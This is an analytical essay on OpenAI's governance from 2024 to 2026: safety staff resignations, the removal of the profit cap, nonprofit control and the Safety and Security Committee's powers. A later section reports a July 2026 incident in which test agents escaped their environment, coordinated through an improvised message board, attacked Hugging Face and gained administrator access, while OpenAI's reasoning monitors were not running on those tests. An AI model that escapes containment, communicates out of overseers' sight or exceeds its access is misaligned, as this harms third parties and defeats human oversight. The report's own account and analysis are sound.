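The departures of 2026 are weaker evidence. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) names four people who left safety or ethics roles: Heidecke, Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group. If about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, as Kolter testified, around 36 would leave each year at the normal rate. These four were unusually senior, but many senior people in other jobs left too. Fortune lists several, including the heads of applications, enterprise sales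 and the Sora video app. Lightcap left that August to start something new.

Competition for staff also explains some of the movement. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that a group of employees left Murati's company in January 2026 to return to OpenAI. One of them, Barret Zoph, left OpenAI again five months later. Someone who changes employers this often probably isn't judging each one's ethics. Leike's move to Anthropic was more clearly a judgment on OpenAI, because he had just explained what he disliked about it, but a rival's offer still made it much easier for him to resign.

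Anthropic has also lost worried employees. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) covers resignations at Anthropic and OpenAI in a single week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who had led research on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organization, how hard it was to let values govern actions. An OpenAI researcher resigned over plans to put advertising in ChatGPT, according to KFGO. OpenAI had also fired a safety executive who opposed its plan to allow erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false".

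The most widely read resignation was that of Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 warning that AI could cause human extinction. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) quotes his statement that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and reports that a senior colleague publicly agreed. Coxon had spent three years training models at Anthropic and OpenAI rather than working on a safety team. His main complaint was about the race to build powerful AI, so his resignation is weak evidence of whether Anthropic had kept its specific promises.

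When Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google in 2023, he said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and that Google had acted very responsibly. Google has had bitter disputes, including one in 2020 over the exit of Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team. But Google DeepMind seems to have had fewer public resignations over catastrophic risk than OpenAI. Some of its British staff have reportedly had contracts that stop them from joining a rival for up to a year, which may discourage people from leaving.

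xAI's best-known departures have been those of its founders. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left in February 2026 with friendly messages, while Musk implied that he had pushed them out. Neither presented his exit as a protest over safety. Yet xAI scored far below OpenAI in the *AI Safety Index*, so a lack of safety resignations is not a sign of good safety practices. A company may have few such resignations because it hired few people who worry about catastrophic risk. OpenAI had more of these people than most companies, partly because it had promised so much.

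Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a common pattern at technology companies. Executives support a safety team for a while, but then commercial pressure grows, the team loses its funding, and some of its members speak out. Superalignment fits this description well, though nobody knows how often safety teams avoid this outcome.

### When does a threat to resign work?

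The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), wrote that people can respond to an organization's decline by leaving (exit) or by complaining from within (voice). The possibility of exit can make complaints more effective, because managers have a reason to listen to people they might lose. But the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organization loses its most determined critics.

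Both effects are visible at OpenAI. The threat in the employees' letter of November 2023 was very effective, but it constrained the board rather than the chief executive.

Safety researchers have much less power than this by themselves. Customers may notice within days if an engineer who keeps ChatGPT running resigns, but the company can lose a researcher who studies the control of future AI and still release its next model on schedule, perhaps even sooner. A threat to resign by safety staff is therefore likely to work only if other employees or the public would support them, or if the company needs their approval to proceed, and even the members of the Safety Advisory Group can't block a release by leaving.

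Before a decision, executives can keep a safety employee by giving way, but once that person has left, giving way won't bring them back, and the only remaining pressure comes from what they say in public. Heidecke's quiet exit put less public pressure on OpenAI than Leike's did.

Staying can accomplish more than leaving. If Murati had resigned over her complaints about Altman in 2022, she would not have been there a year later to check what he told her about GPT-4 Turbo. But people who stay in the hope of preventing something worse can end up contributing to what they object to, and outsiders can't easily tell which of the two someone is doing.

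Employees can also apply pressure without threatening to leave. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 people at leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for the ability to pace AI development, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Korbak and colleagues say that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August. The letter probably made the slowdown easier to justify inside the company, although the Hugging Face hack was a more immediate reason for it.

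A resignation can instead have an effect by drawing public attention. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that Coxon's post received more than 100 million views within days and that three senators with very different views on AI then backed the same bill. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #81* that calls by AI companies' chief executives for a slowdown drew still more attention to the risks. Altman promised access for outside evaluators three days after Coxon's post, but the post was only part of the reason, since he was also responding to the hack and to a similar pledge from Anthropic.

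Anthropic could make that pledge, and put OpenAI under pressure to match it, because Amodei and his colleagues had left OpenAI almost six years earlier. Their exit removed some of OpenAI's strongest internal advocates for safety. It also gave OpenAI a competitor that may have made it hurry, but that competes partly on its reputation for caution. Fortune reports that some other former employees joined in urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from removing the nonprofit's control over the company.

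## Why was the profit cap abandoned, and what replaced it?

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the cap on investors' profits and the nonprofit's control of the business, the two main restraints it had adopted in 2019. After ten months of dispute with critics and talks with two state attorneys general, OpenAI removed the cap, but the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors and to stop releases it considers unsafe.

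### The December 2024 plan

OpenAI planned to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The PBC would run the business without the nonprofit, which would exchange its claim on profits for some of the shares and do charitable work in "health care, education, and science". OpenAI (2024) did not mention the cap in its announcement, but ordinary shares have no limit on returns, and Fortune (2024) reported that the cap was likely to change.

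OpenAI abandoned the profit cap mainly to raise more money. In 2019 it estimated that it would need about $10 billion to build AGI, but by 2024 big companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI. OpenAI said investors wanted to back it but, for sums this large, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". OpenAI's lawyers later wrote in a letter to California's attorney general that many potential investors had turned the company down because of its structure.

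Some investors had made their funding conditional on a restructuring. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless the company restructured. The open letter *Not for Private Gain* quotes a court filing in which OpenAI said the terms let investors escape certain funding commitments or take their money back with interest if it failed to "simplify its capital structure".

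OpenAI had agreed to these conditions. Schelling's house buyer protected their price limit by making a bet they would lose if they paid more. OpenAI did the reverse by taking money on terms that left the nonprofit's directors unable to keep the profit cap without putting billions of dollars at risk. The letter's signatories asked the attorneys general to find out whether the board had formally approved that funding and what it had known at the time.

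Altman gave another reason in a May 2025 letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) published. He wrote that the cap had made sense when "there might be one dominant AGI effort" but didn't in "a world of many great AGI companies". A company that built AGI alone might collect a large part of the world's income, so a cap would matter a great deal. If several companies built it, competition would push down their prices, and perhaps none would earn enough to reach a cap.

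This explains why the cap might matter less, but not why OpenAI had to remove it, since a cap that nobody expects to reach costs investors nothing. The investors who wanted it gone either saw some chance of exceeding it or disliked owning an unusual asset that was hard to price and sell. OpenAI made a better argument in the court filing, which was that its rivals all offered ordinary shares, so investors and researchers who disliked the cap could easily go elsewhere.

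### The objections to ending nonprofit control

*Not for Private Gain* was backed by a coalition that included ten former OpenAI employees and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. Its best argument was that the profit cap and the nonprofit's control were separate matters. Investors had complained about a complicated system of profit shares, but OpenAI had never explained why simplifying it meant ending the nonprofit's control.

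The only public reason OpenAI had given for that part of the plan was that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". The coalition replied that the board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so served the mission. The change would therefore matter only when investors' interests and the mission conflicted, which was the situation the 2019 structure was designed for.

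The coalition also argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control of OpenAI. It compared the plan to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. The comparison is a little unfair, because the nonprofit would also have little influence over AGI if the company it controlled ran out of money. But OpenAI's mission was never to win the race to AGI, and the coalition thought the nonprofit's duty to humanity was the main reason to prefer OpenAI to its rivals.

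Miles Brundage, who had led the AGI Readiness team until that October, saw "red flags" in the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). OpenAI had not explained how it would distribute voting rights. Brundage also worried that a rich nonprofit working on other things would leave the PBC free to become a "normal company".

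### Why OpenAI kept nonprofit control but not the cap

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the change more directly to "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. Jennings had begun her review in October 2024, before OpenAI published its plan. Delaware law makes the attorney general the representative of a charity's beneficiaries, here all of humanity, so she could have challenged the plan in court.

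This is some of the best evidence that an outside enforcer changed what OpenAI's leaders did. Usually nobody knows how a company would have behaved without a constraint, but OpenAI had published its preferred plan a little over four months earlier. The directors may have had another motive. In February 2025 Musk led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the charity to fend off a takeover. Those rights would protect the existing directors as well as the mission.

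As the coalition had argued, OpenAI didn't need to remove the nonprofit's control to satisfy its investors. In *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*, O'Brien and Beaty (2025) quote Altman as saying the new plan was "well over the bar of what we need to be able to fundraise". He said it might be easier to raise money as a "fully normal company", but that OpenAI didn't want to be one. PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* quotes him as saying investors were "happy to continue to fund us".

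The cap was different from nonprofit control because investors had made removing the cap close to a condition of their funding. The attorneys general also had less reason to defend the cap, because the nonprofit's right to profits above it was a financial asset that the charity could in principle exchange for shares of equal value. Control is much harder to put a price on. Jennings's stated aims fit this explanation. She wanted the nonprofit to keep control and be treated fairly financially, but she did not list keeping the cap as an aim.

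A week after the reversal, Not For Private Gain (2025) warned that the nonprofit's "control" might mean very little. The old company's operating agreement put its duty to the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". By default, a PBC's directors only have to balance its mission against shareholders' interests, even if a charity appointed them. The nonprofit could dismiss directors who chose profit, but their replacements would have the same legal duties and might make the same choice. Only large shareholders can sue a PBC for neglecting its public purpose, and the coalition knew of no reported case of this in the more than ten years that Delaware's PBC law had existed.

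The coalition asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI state in the PBC's founding document that the mission takes priority. In October, the attorneys general required this for safety and security, but not for the rest of the business.

### What changed in October 2025

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025. The table draws mainly on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which compared the result with the old structure and the original plan.

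| | 2019–2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the mission must come before profit | Always | Never | In safety and security matters |
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full management control | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints directors and can halt releases |
| Limit on investors' returns | Yes | Not mentioned | None |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | A small capped stake, plus profits above the caps | Shares reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
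| Charter's promise to stop competing | Yes | Not mentioned | PBC must publish the Charter |

The coalition thought the outcome still went against OpenAI's charitable mission, but called it "a substantial improvement" on the 2024 plan. The nonprofit has less control than it did under the old structure, when it managed the whole business and could have put the mission first in any decision, from prices to lobbying. It now has strong rights over some decisions and weak, indirect ones over the others.

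### The shares that appoint the directors

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the PBC when the deal closed. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The nonprofit's control comes from a separate class of shares, the Class N stock, because a shareholder with 26% can't normally choose a company's directors.

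The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI that describes how this works. Under paragraph 2, the nonprofit has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors for as long as it holds the Class N stock, and it can also remove them. Paragraph 7 protects this power by requiring the nonprofit's written approval before the PBC can change its mission, sell the company, issue more Class N stock or, with some exceptions for Class B stock, create new shares that vote on directors.

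The other shareholders can't appoint directors, but they can help to remove them. The coalition found in the PBC's certificate of incorporation that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can dismiss a director, though the other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share has one vote and the nonprofit votes its 26% against removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote for it. That percentage falls as OpenAI issues new shares and dilutes the nonprofit's stake. If the stake shrank to 10%, about 74% of the remaining shares would be enough.

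*We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) points out that the nonprofit could even sell all its ordinary shares and still appoint the board. It would lose its votes against removing directors, but it would also have much less money tied to the share price, which might make it a more impartial judge of safety. Paragraph 2 also lets the nonprofit's board give up the Class N stock, although doing so would presumably count as a change of control that the attorneys general must be told about first.

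A bigger weakness is that the two boards are mostly the same people. When the deal closed, the nonprofit had eight directors, including Altman, and seven of them also sat on the PBC's board. If the PBC's directors neglected the mission, the power to dismiss them would lie mostly in their own hands. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", and it does keep the nonprofit's directors informed about what the company is doing, which the board of 2023 often wasn't.

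Several paragraphs of the memorandum try to limit the conflict of interest:

- **Paragraph 10:** The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, may not be a PBC director, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- **Paragraph 14:** Within a year, at least one more of the nonprofit's existing directors must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- **Paragraph 15:** Most PBC directors must be independent, but the PBC's own board decides who qualifies.
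- **Paragraph 21:** Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each.

Even with the second separate director, six of the original eight could serve on both boards. The training is also a modest safeguard, particularly because the PBC's own chief compliance officer helps to provide it. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The old board did try to in November 2023, but its defeat supports Weissman's conclusion more than it refutes it.

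### Safety decisions

Paragraph 8 is the part of the new structure closest to the old priority of mission over profit. On safety and security issues, it requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Suppose a model is unusually good at hacking and a two-month delay would cost $3 billion. An ordinary PBC's directors could weigh the $3 billion against the danger, but OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' losses and consider only whether the delay is better for humanity.

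The directors could still reach the convenient answer. OpenAI has long argued that it must stay at the cutting edge to fulfill its mission, so a director could decide that the delay would harm the mission by helping a less careful rival. Paragraph 8 rules out one kind of reason but lets the directors judge the others.

Someone also has to decide which matters involve safety. Anything that comes before the SSC counts, and so would a decision about releasing a dangerous model. It is less clear whether the rule covers a budget that leaves safety researchers short of computing power, or a sales target that makes everyone hurry. The coalition regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying, where a company's commercial interests can easily conflict with its mission. The 2019 rule on directors' conflicts of interest had the same weakness.

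Under paragraph 9, the SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit, and a contract with the PBC must give it "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. Paragraph 11 lets it require safeguards or halt a release even when "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The company's executives therefore can't settle a dispute with the committee by showing that a model passed the tests in the Preparedness Framework, and the committee is less dependent on a document that the company can rewrite.

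A board resolution of September 2024 sets out the committee's exact powers. OpenAI had not published it when the coalition reviewed the deal, and the memorandum quotes only a phrase or two. OpenAI must tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, but the public may not find out if its powers shrink.

The coalition also doubted that part-time directors could supervise thousands of employees without staff of their own. Paragraph 13 could help, because it requires the PBC to provide, free of charge, the research, technology and employees the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. But borrowed employees might hesitate to criticize the company that pays them, so they would be a poor substitute for independent staff.

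### What OpenAI owes the attorneys general

Paragraph 17 of the memorandum also requires the PBC to publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission, which Delaware law doesn't require of PBCs. The paragraph doesn't specify what the reports must contain, so OpenAI could satisfy it with a list of achievements. Paragraph 18 requires the nonprofit's directors to be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter.

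Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to give at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of the following:

- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the PBC's mission
- an amendment that removes its right to appoint directors or materially weakens the Class N stock
- a move of either headquarters out of California

Three weeks is a short time to examine a deal involving a company this large, but under paragraph 20 the attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, and a notice that leaves out required information doesn't count as filed. The nonprofit has to give notice but doesn't need permission, so an attorney general who objected would still have to persuade OpenAI to stop or go to court. Paragraph 24 sends disputes about the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

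These terms are harder to escape than most of OpenAI's earlier promises, because paragraph 27 prevents either side from ending the agreement without the other's written consent. OpenAI's executives can't withdraw by publishing a new version, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Some of the terms are also specific enough for anyone to check, by counting the directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board, for example, or seeing whether an annual report exists.

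Other terms are weaker than they look. Paragraph 4 requires the PBC to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. The coalition welcomed this because the Charter contains the promise to stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI. But the requirement to publish is easier to enforce than the promise itself. The promise isn't in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, and the coalition thought it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

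The attorneys general have legal authority over charities, so they have authority over less of OpenAI now that the charity manages less of the business. They may still supervise the company more closely in practice than before, because they have specific terms to enforce and regular meetings at which to ask questions.

### How much money did the nonprofit give up?

The nonprofit exchanged its right to all profits above the caps for a fixed share of the company. Which of the two is worth more depends on how successful OpenAI becomes.

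Suppose, for illustration, that the capped claims total $1 trillion and OpenAI must pay them before the nonprofit gets anything. If the company is worth *V* trillion dollars, the nonprofit gets *V* − 1 trillion dollars under the cap, or nothing if *V* is less than 1. With 26% of the shares, it gets 0.26*V* trillion dollars.

| Total value of OpenAI | Nonprofit's amount under the cap | Nonprofit's amount with 26% |
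|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | About $350 billion | About $350 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The two arrangements pay the same when *V* − 1 = 0.26*V*, so *V* = 1 ÷ 0.74, or about $1.35 trillion. The nonprofit gets more under the cap than from ordinary shares only if OpenAI is worth more than that. PBS reported during Musk's trial in spring 2026 that OpenAI was worth $852 billion. At that value, the nonprofit in this example would get nothing under the cap and about $222 billion with a 26% share.

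The example leaves out several things. The nonprofit also had a capped stake, reportedly about 2% in 2023, so it would have received something even if OpenAI's value were low. New investors will dilute the nonprofit's 26%. The example also treats OpenAI's value as one payment on one day, but the company would have paid out profits over many years, while at least some of the caps rose by 20% a year.

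The figure of $1 trillion is also a guess, because OpenAI has not published its caps in full. The judge in Musk's case put the total at more than $250 billion. If it were exactly $250 billion, the nonprofit would receive the same amount under either arrangement at about $338 billion, and more under the capped one at $500 billion. But if every cap had risen by 20% a year, a total of $250 billion would have grown to more than $1 trillion within eight years.

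Uncertainty about OpenAI's future matters even more. Suppose investors value the company at $500 billion because they see a 5% chance that it will be worth $10 trillion and a 95% chance that it will be worth nothing. The nonprofit's 26% is worth $130 billion on average, as before. But its claim under the cap has a 5% chance of being worth $9 trillion, which averages to $450 billion. If OpenAI were instead certain to be worth $500 billion, the same claim would be worth nothing. The value of the nonprofit's old rights therefore depended heavily on the chance of extreme success, a prospect OpenAI's leaders had talked about for years.

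The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to additional shares later, which compensates it for part of this loss. The warrant pays out if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would require growth of about 17% a year. It would probably add to the $2.6 trillion in the example, but OpenAI has not disclosed enough to calculate how much. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that, according to a new tax filing, the nonprofit had $140.2 billion in shares and rights to a further $26.8 billion, presumably the warrant, at the end of 2025.

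The coalition's worry that the warrant would make the nonprofit favor speed over caution is reasonable but may be overstated. OpenAI says the payment depends on the share price when the warrant expires, so reaching the target early would earn nothing extra. The 26% stake creates more constant pressure, because the nonprofit now gains from almost anything that makes the company more valuable. Under the cap, it stood to gain most from extremely profitable outcomes.

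There is a good argument for the exchange. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" and would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Under the old terms, it might have waited decades for a surplus that never came. And if the cap would have stopped OpenAI from raising enough money to compete, the $9 trillion was never really available. But if AGI makes OpenAI one of the richest companies in history, the public will have lost most of what the cap was supposed to give it.

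### Did the nonprofit get a fair price?

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that OpenAI's nonprofit had given up significant value in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion, and again in the 2025 recapitalization, without adequately evaluating what it got in return, according to Piedmont Exedra. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and his opinions rested on facts that Musk's lawyers had asked him to assume.

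Microsoft's lawyer, Randall Jackson, replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion. He asked whether lack of money kept the nonprofit from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer answered that the nonprofit could have had more if the board had done its job.

The $200 billion, though impressive, doesn't answer Schizer's criticism. A museum that sells a $300 million painting for $200 million has made a bad deal, even if it has plenty of money afterward. The nonprofit's original goal was also much larger than an ordinary charity's. If AGI replaces a great deal of human work and its benefits are to be shared with eight billion people, $200 billion would provide only $25 each.

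OpenAI's expert, John Coates of Harvard Law School, gave a better reply. Local News Matters reports that he rejected the claim of unfair treatment and said some of Schizer's opinions had no quantitative analysis behind them. The missing analysis matters because, as the invented example shows, nobody can tell whether the 2025 exchange was fair without estimating the caps, the warrant and the chance of enormous profits.

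In 2025, OpenAI's directors had independent financial advisers assess the exchange, and Delaware hired its own adviser, the investment bank Moelis. California relied partly on several representations from OpenAI, including that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, when it agreed in paragraph 22 not to object. These assessments don't appear to have been published, so the public, which is supposed to benefit from the money, has no way to check whether the nonprofit received a fair price.

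### The word "safely" in the tax filing

OpenAI's nonprofit must describe its mission in its annual tax return. In the return for 2023, the mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the return for 2024, which became public in November 2025, it was only to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor, noticed the change and took it as a sign that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of safety.

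The deletion of "safely" looks less dramatic because OpenAI had added the word only in 2022, as Willison (2026) found in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. Gioino reports that it was in every earlier filing, but her own list of the texts shows otherwise. The earlier versions did mention safety in phrases such as "safe AI technology", while the 2024 text doesn't mention it at all. OpenAI also removed the statement, present since 2016, that it was free from the need to make money. That removal arguably revealed more about how the organization had changed.

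OpenAI's certificate of incorporation sets out its legal purpose. The description in its tax return does not, although the Internal Revenue Service can use it to judge whether a charity deserves its tax exemption. *Not for Private Gain* quotes the April 2020 version of the certificate, in which OpenAI's purpose is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and not "the private gain of any person". OpenAI did not change this statement of purpose when it deleted "safely" from the tax description. The shorter description closely matches language that had been in the certificate for years.

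The certificate may also contain more about safety than the one sentence on the tax form, since Delaware describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology". Paragraph 3 of the California memorandum kept the certificate's mission as it stood at the recapitalization and gave the PBC the same mission.

Ebrahim argued that it would be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety if neither organization's mission mentioned it. He has a point about the old company's operating agreement, which had legal force and described the mission as ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed". That agreement gave the mission priority across the whole business. Paragraph 8 now gives the attorneys general a more explicit safety duty to enforce, but it covers only decisions that OpenAI treats as safety decisions.

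## Has the nonprofit restrained OpenAI since 2025?

The recapitalization left the nonprofit's strongest powers over safety. The best evidence that its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) uses those powers is the testimony of the committee's chair, Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, at Musk's trial on 12 May 2026.

### The delays Kolter described

Kolter told the court that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". In many other cases, he said, its requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed a model. He said there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition of critics that fought the restructuring, quoted his testimony in a September review of OpenAI's record and called it encouraging.

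Kolter had an interest in making his committee sound effective. But he was under oath, other directors and executives would know if he was wrong, and the critics who publicized his answer had no reason to exaggerate it.

The public still doesn't know which models he meant in his testimony, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee, so it is hard to judge whether the committee constrained OpenAI's leaders. One or both of the formal requests may predate the recapitalization, because the committee has had the power to delay releases since September 2024.

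People outside OpenAI also don't know whether management would have waited without the requests. Nobody would push back against a delay that the engineers already wanted, so the lack of pushback doesn't show that the requests made OpenAI give anything up.

The number of formal requests could also understate the committee's influence, because executives who expect a refusal may finish the safeguards before they ask for approval, or not ask at all.

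Informal delays may matter more than formal ones. Suppose OpenAI plans to launch a model in four days, and the committee asks for a test that takes ten. The launch slips by six days without a vote to stop it. Part-time directors can ask for data much more easily than they can confront a chief executive. A short delay to one model also threatens the company far less than dismissing Altman did in 2023.

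### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

All the interventions Kolter described concerned models awaiting the committee's review. In July 2026, during internal tests, OpenAI lost control of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so a committee that looked only at planned releases would not have reviewed it.

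According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers and copied several private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems.

The table is based on the accounts in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

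| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission | It did not make the leaders of the later security response aware of the board |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents using the board | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity brought down an internal service | Security staff removed the access they knew about and began repairs |
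| About 7–8 July | The service was working again | OpenAI restarted the tests, and agents were soon back online |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its models |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert | Staff began stopping tests and traced the attack to OpenAI |
| 21 July | The public learned that OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

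People at OpenAI had noticed the message board twice by the end of June, but those in charge of the July response didn't know it existed. They repaired the service without understanding what the agents had been using it for. Rebuilding the service incidentally erased the board, and the agents soon found another way to communicate.

The decision of 27 June is harder to defend than the failure in May, because staff had linked suspicious activity to a particular test and could have stopped it. They advised that stopping "was not required". Senator Josh Hawley later called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Stopping the test might only have postponed the attack, though, if OpenAI had then restarted it without finding out how the agents were communicating,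 which is roughly what happened in July.

Commercial pressure doesn't obviously explain these decisions. No customer was waiting for the internal model, so investigating for a few more days would probably have done OpenAI little harm, although a long halt could have delayed other models. Poor communication between teams is a simpler explanation, but not a very reassuring one, because it would mean OpenAI failed to take a fairly easy precaution.

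OpenAI has systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the attack. In March it had published an account of how it used such monitoring on its internal coding agents.

According to OpenAI's timeline, agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, nine days before OpenAI realized its models were responsible. OpenAI says an alert from its own monitoring led investigators to the agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit in November, alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it. Both versions may be partly right, since Hugging Face's announcement could have helped investigators understand what the alert meant. Either way, Hugging Face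 discovered the attack before OpenAI did.

### What did the SSC know?

Three days after the disclosure, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI does not appear to have said whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in May and June, or consulted it before restarting the tests. Kolter had not commented publicly by mid-September, according to a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report (Сизов, 2026).

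The committee probably knew little or nothing, because the leaders of the security response could not have told it about a message board they had never heard of. In 2023 the directors complained that Altman kept information from them. In 2026 the warning stayed with one team, a more ordinary problem that may be harder to fix, since even an honest chief executive can't pass on a warning that never reaches him. OpenAI could reduce the problem by having certain events, such as an agent going online without permission, automatically stop a test and trigger a report to the committee. The response would then not depend on staff recognizing how serious the event was.

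The committee seems to have had the authority to demand such a rule. The restructuring agreements give it oversight of safety practices in "model development and deployment", so its responsibilities begin before a model is ready for release. But OpenAI has not published the contract setting out the committee's approval right, and outsiders can't tell whether restarting an internal test needs its approval.

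Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the requirement that directors consider only the mission in safety matters, citing the hack and other incidents. These incidents seem to be weak evidence for that rating, because the requirement concerns directors' reasons, and no public evidence shows that directors made the June and July decisions or weighed shareholders' interests in them. The hack is better evidence that the nonprofit had no reliable way to learn about danger inside the company.

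After the attack, OpenAI locked away the model that had driven it, delayed its largest training runs, isolated its tests more strictly and put more computing power into monitoring. It also let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigate the agents' behavior and publish their own findings. In September it disclosed further incidents and set up a process for reporting them. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) covered the August training delay, the most expensive of these changes.

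It isn't clear how much of this the nonprofit caused. OpenAI does not appear to have said that the committee required the slowdown or played any part in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Executives had other reasons to act, including bad publicity and the risk to their own systems. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October wrote to the committee because, in Korbak and colleagues' words, it holds "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". The committee does not seem to have replied publicly.

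### The restructuring agreements after a year

In its September review, Not For Private Gain checked what was publicly known about twenty commitments that OpenAI had made to the attorneys general.

| Coalition's verdict | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Keeping its headquarters in California; publishing the Charter; letting the SSC require safeguards |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meeting the attorneys general; training directors who sit on both boards |
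| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission in safety decisions; giving the nonprofit enough staff; having mostly independent directors |
| Uncertain | 1 | Setting up independent board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | Appointing a second director who serves only the nonprofit; publishing an annual report |

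The coalition has opposed OpenAI's plans since 2025, yet it found no definite breach. But it could confirm only five of the twenty commitments, and it gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt on eight more. Most of the confirmed commitments are also easy to keep, such as staying in San Francisco and leaving the Charter on its website. Outsiders can't check most of the terms that could force OpenAI to give something up, such as the SSC's approval right.

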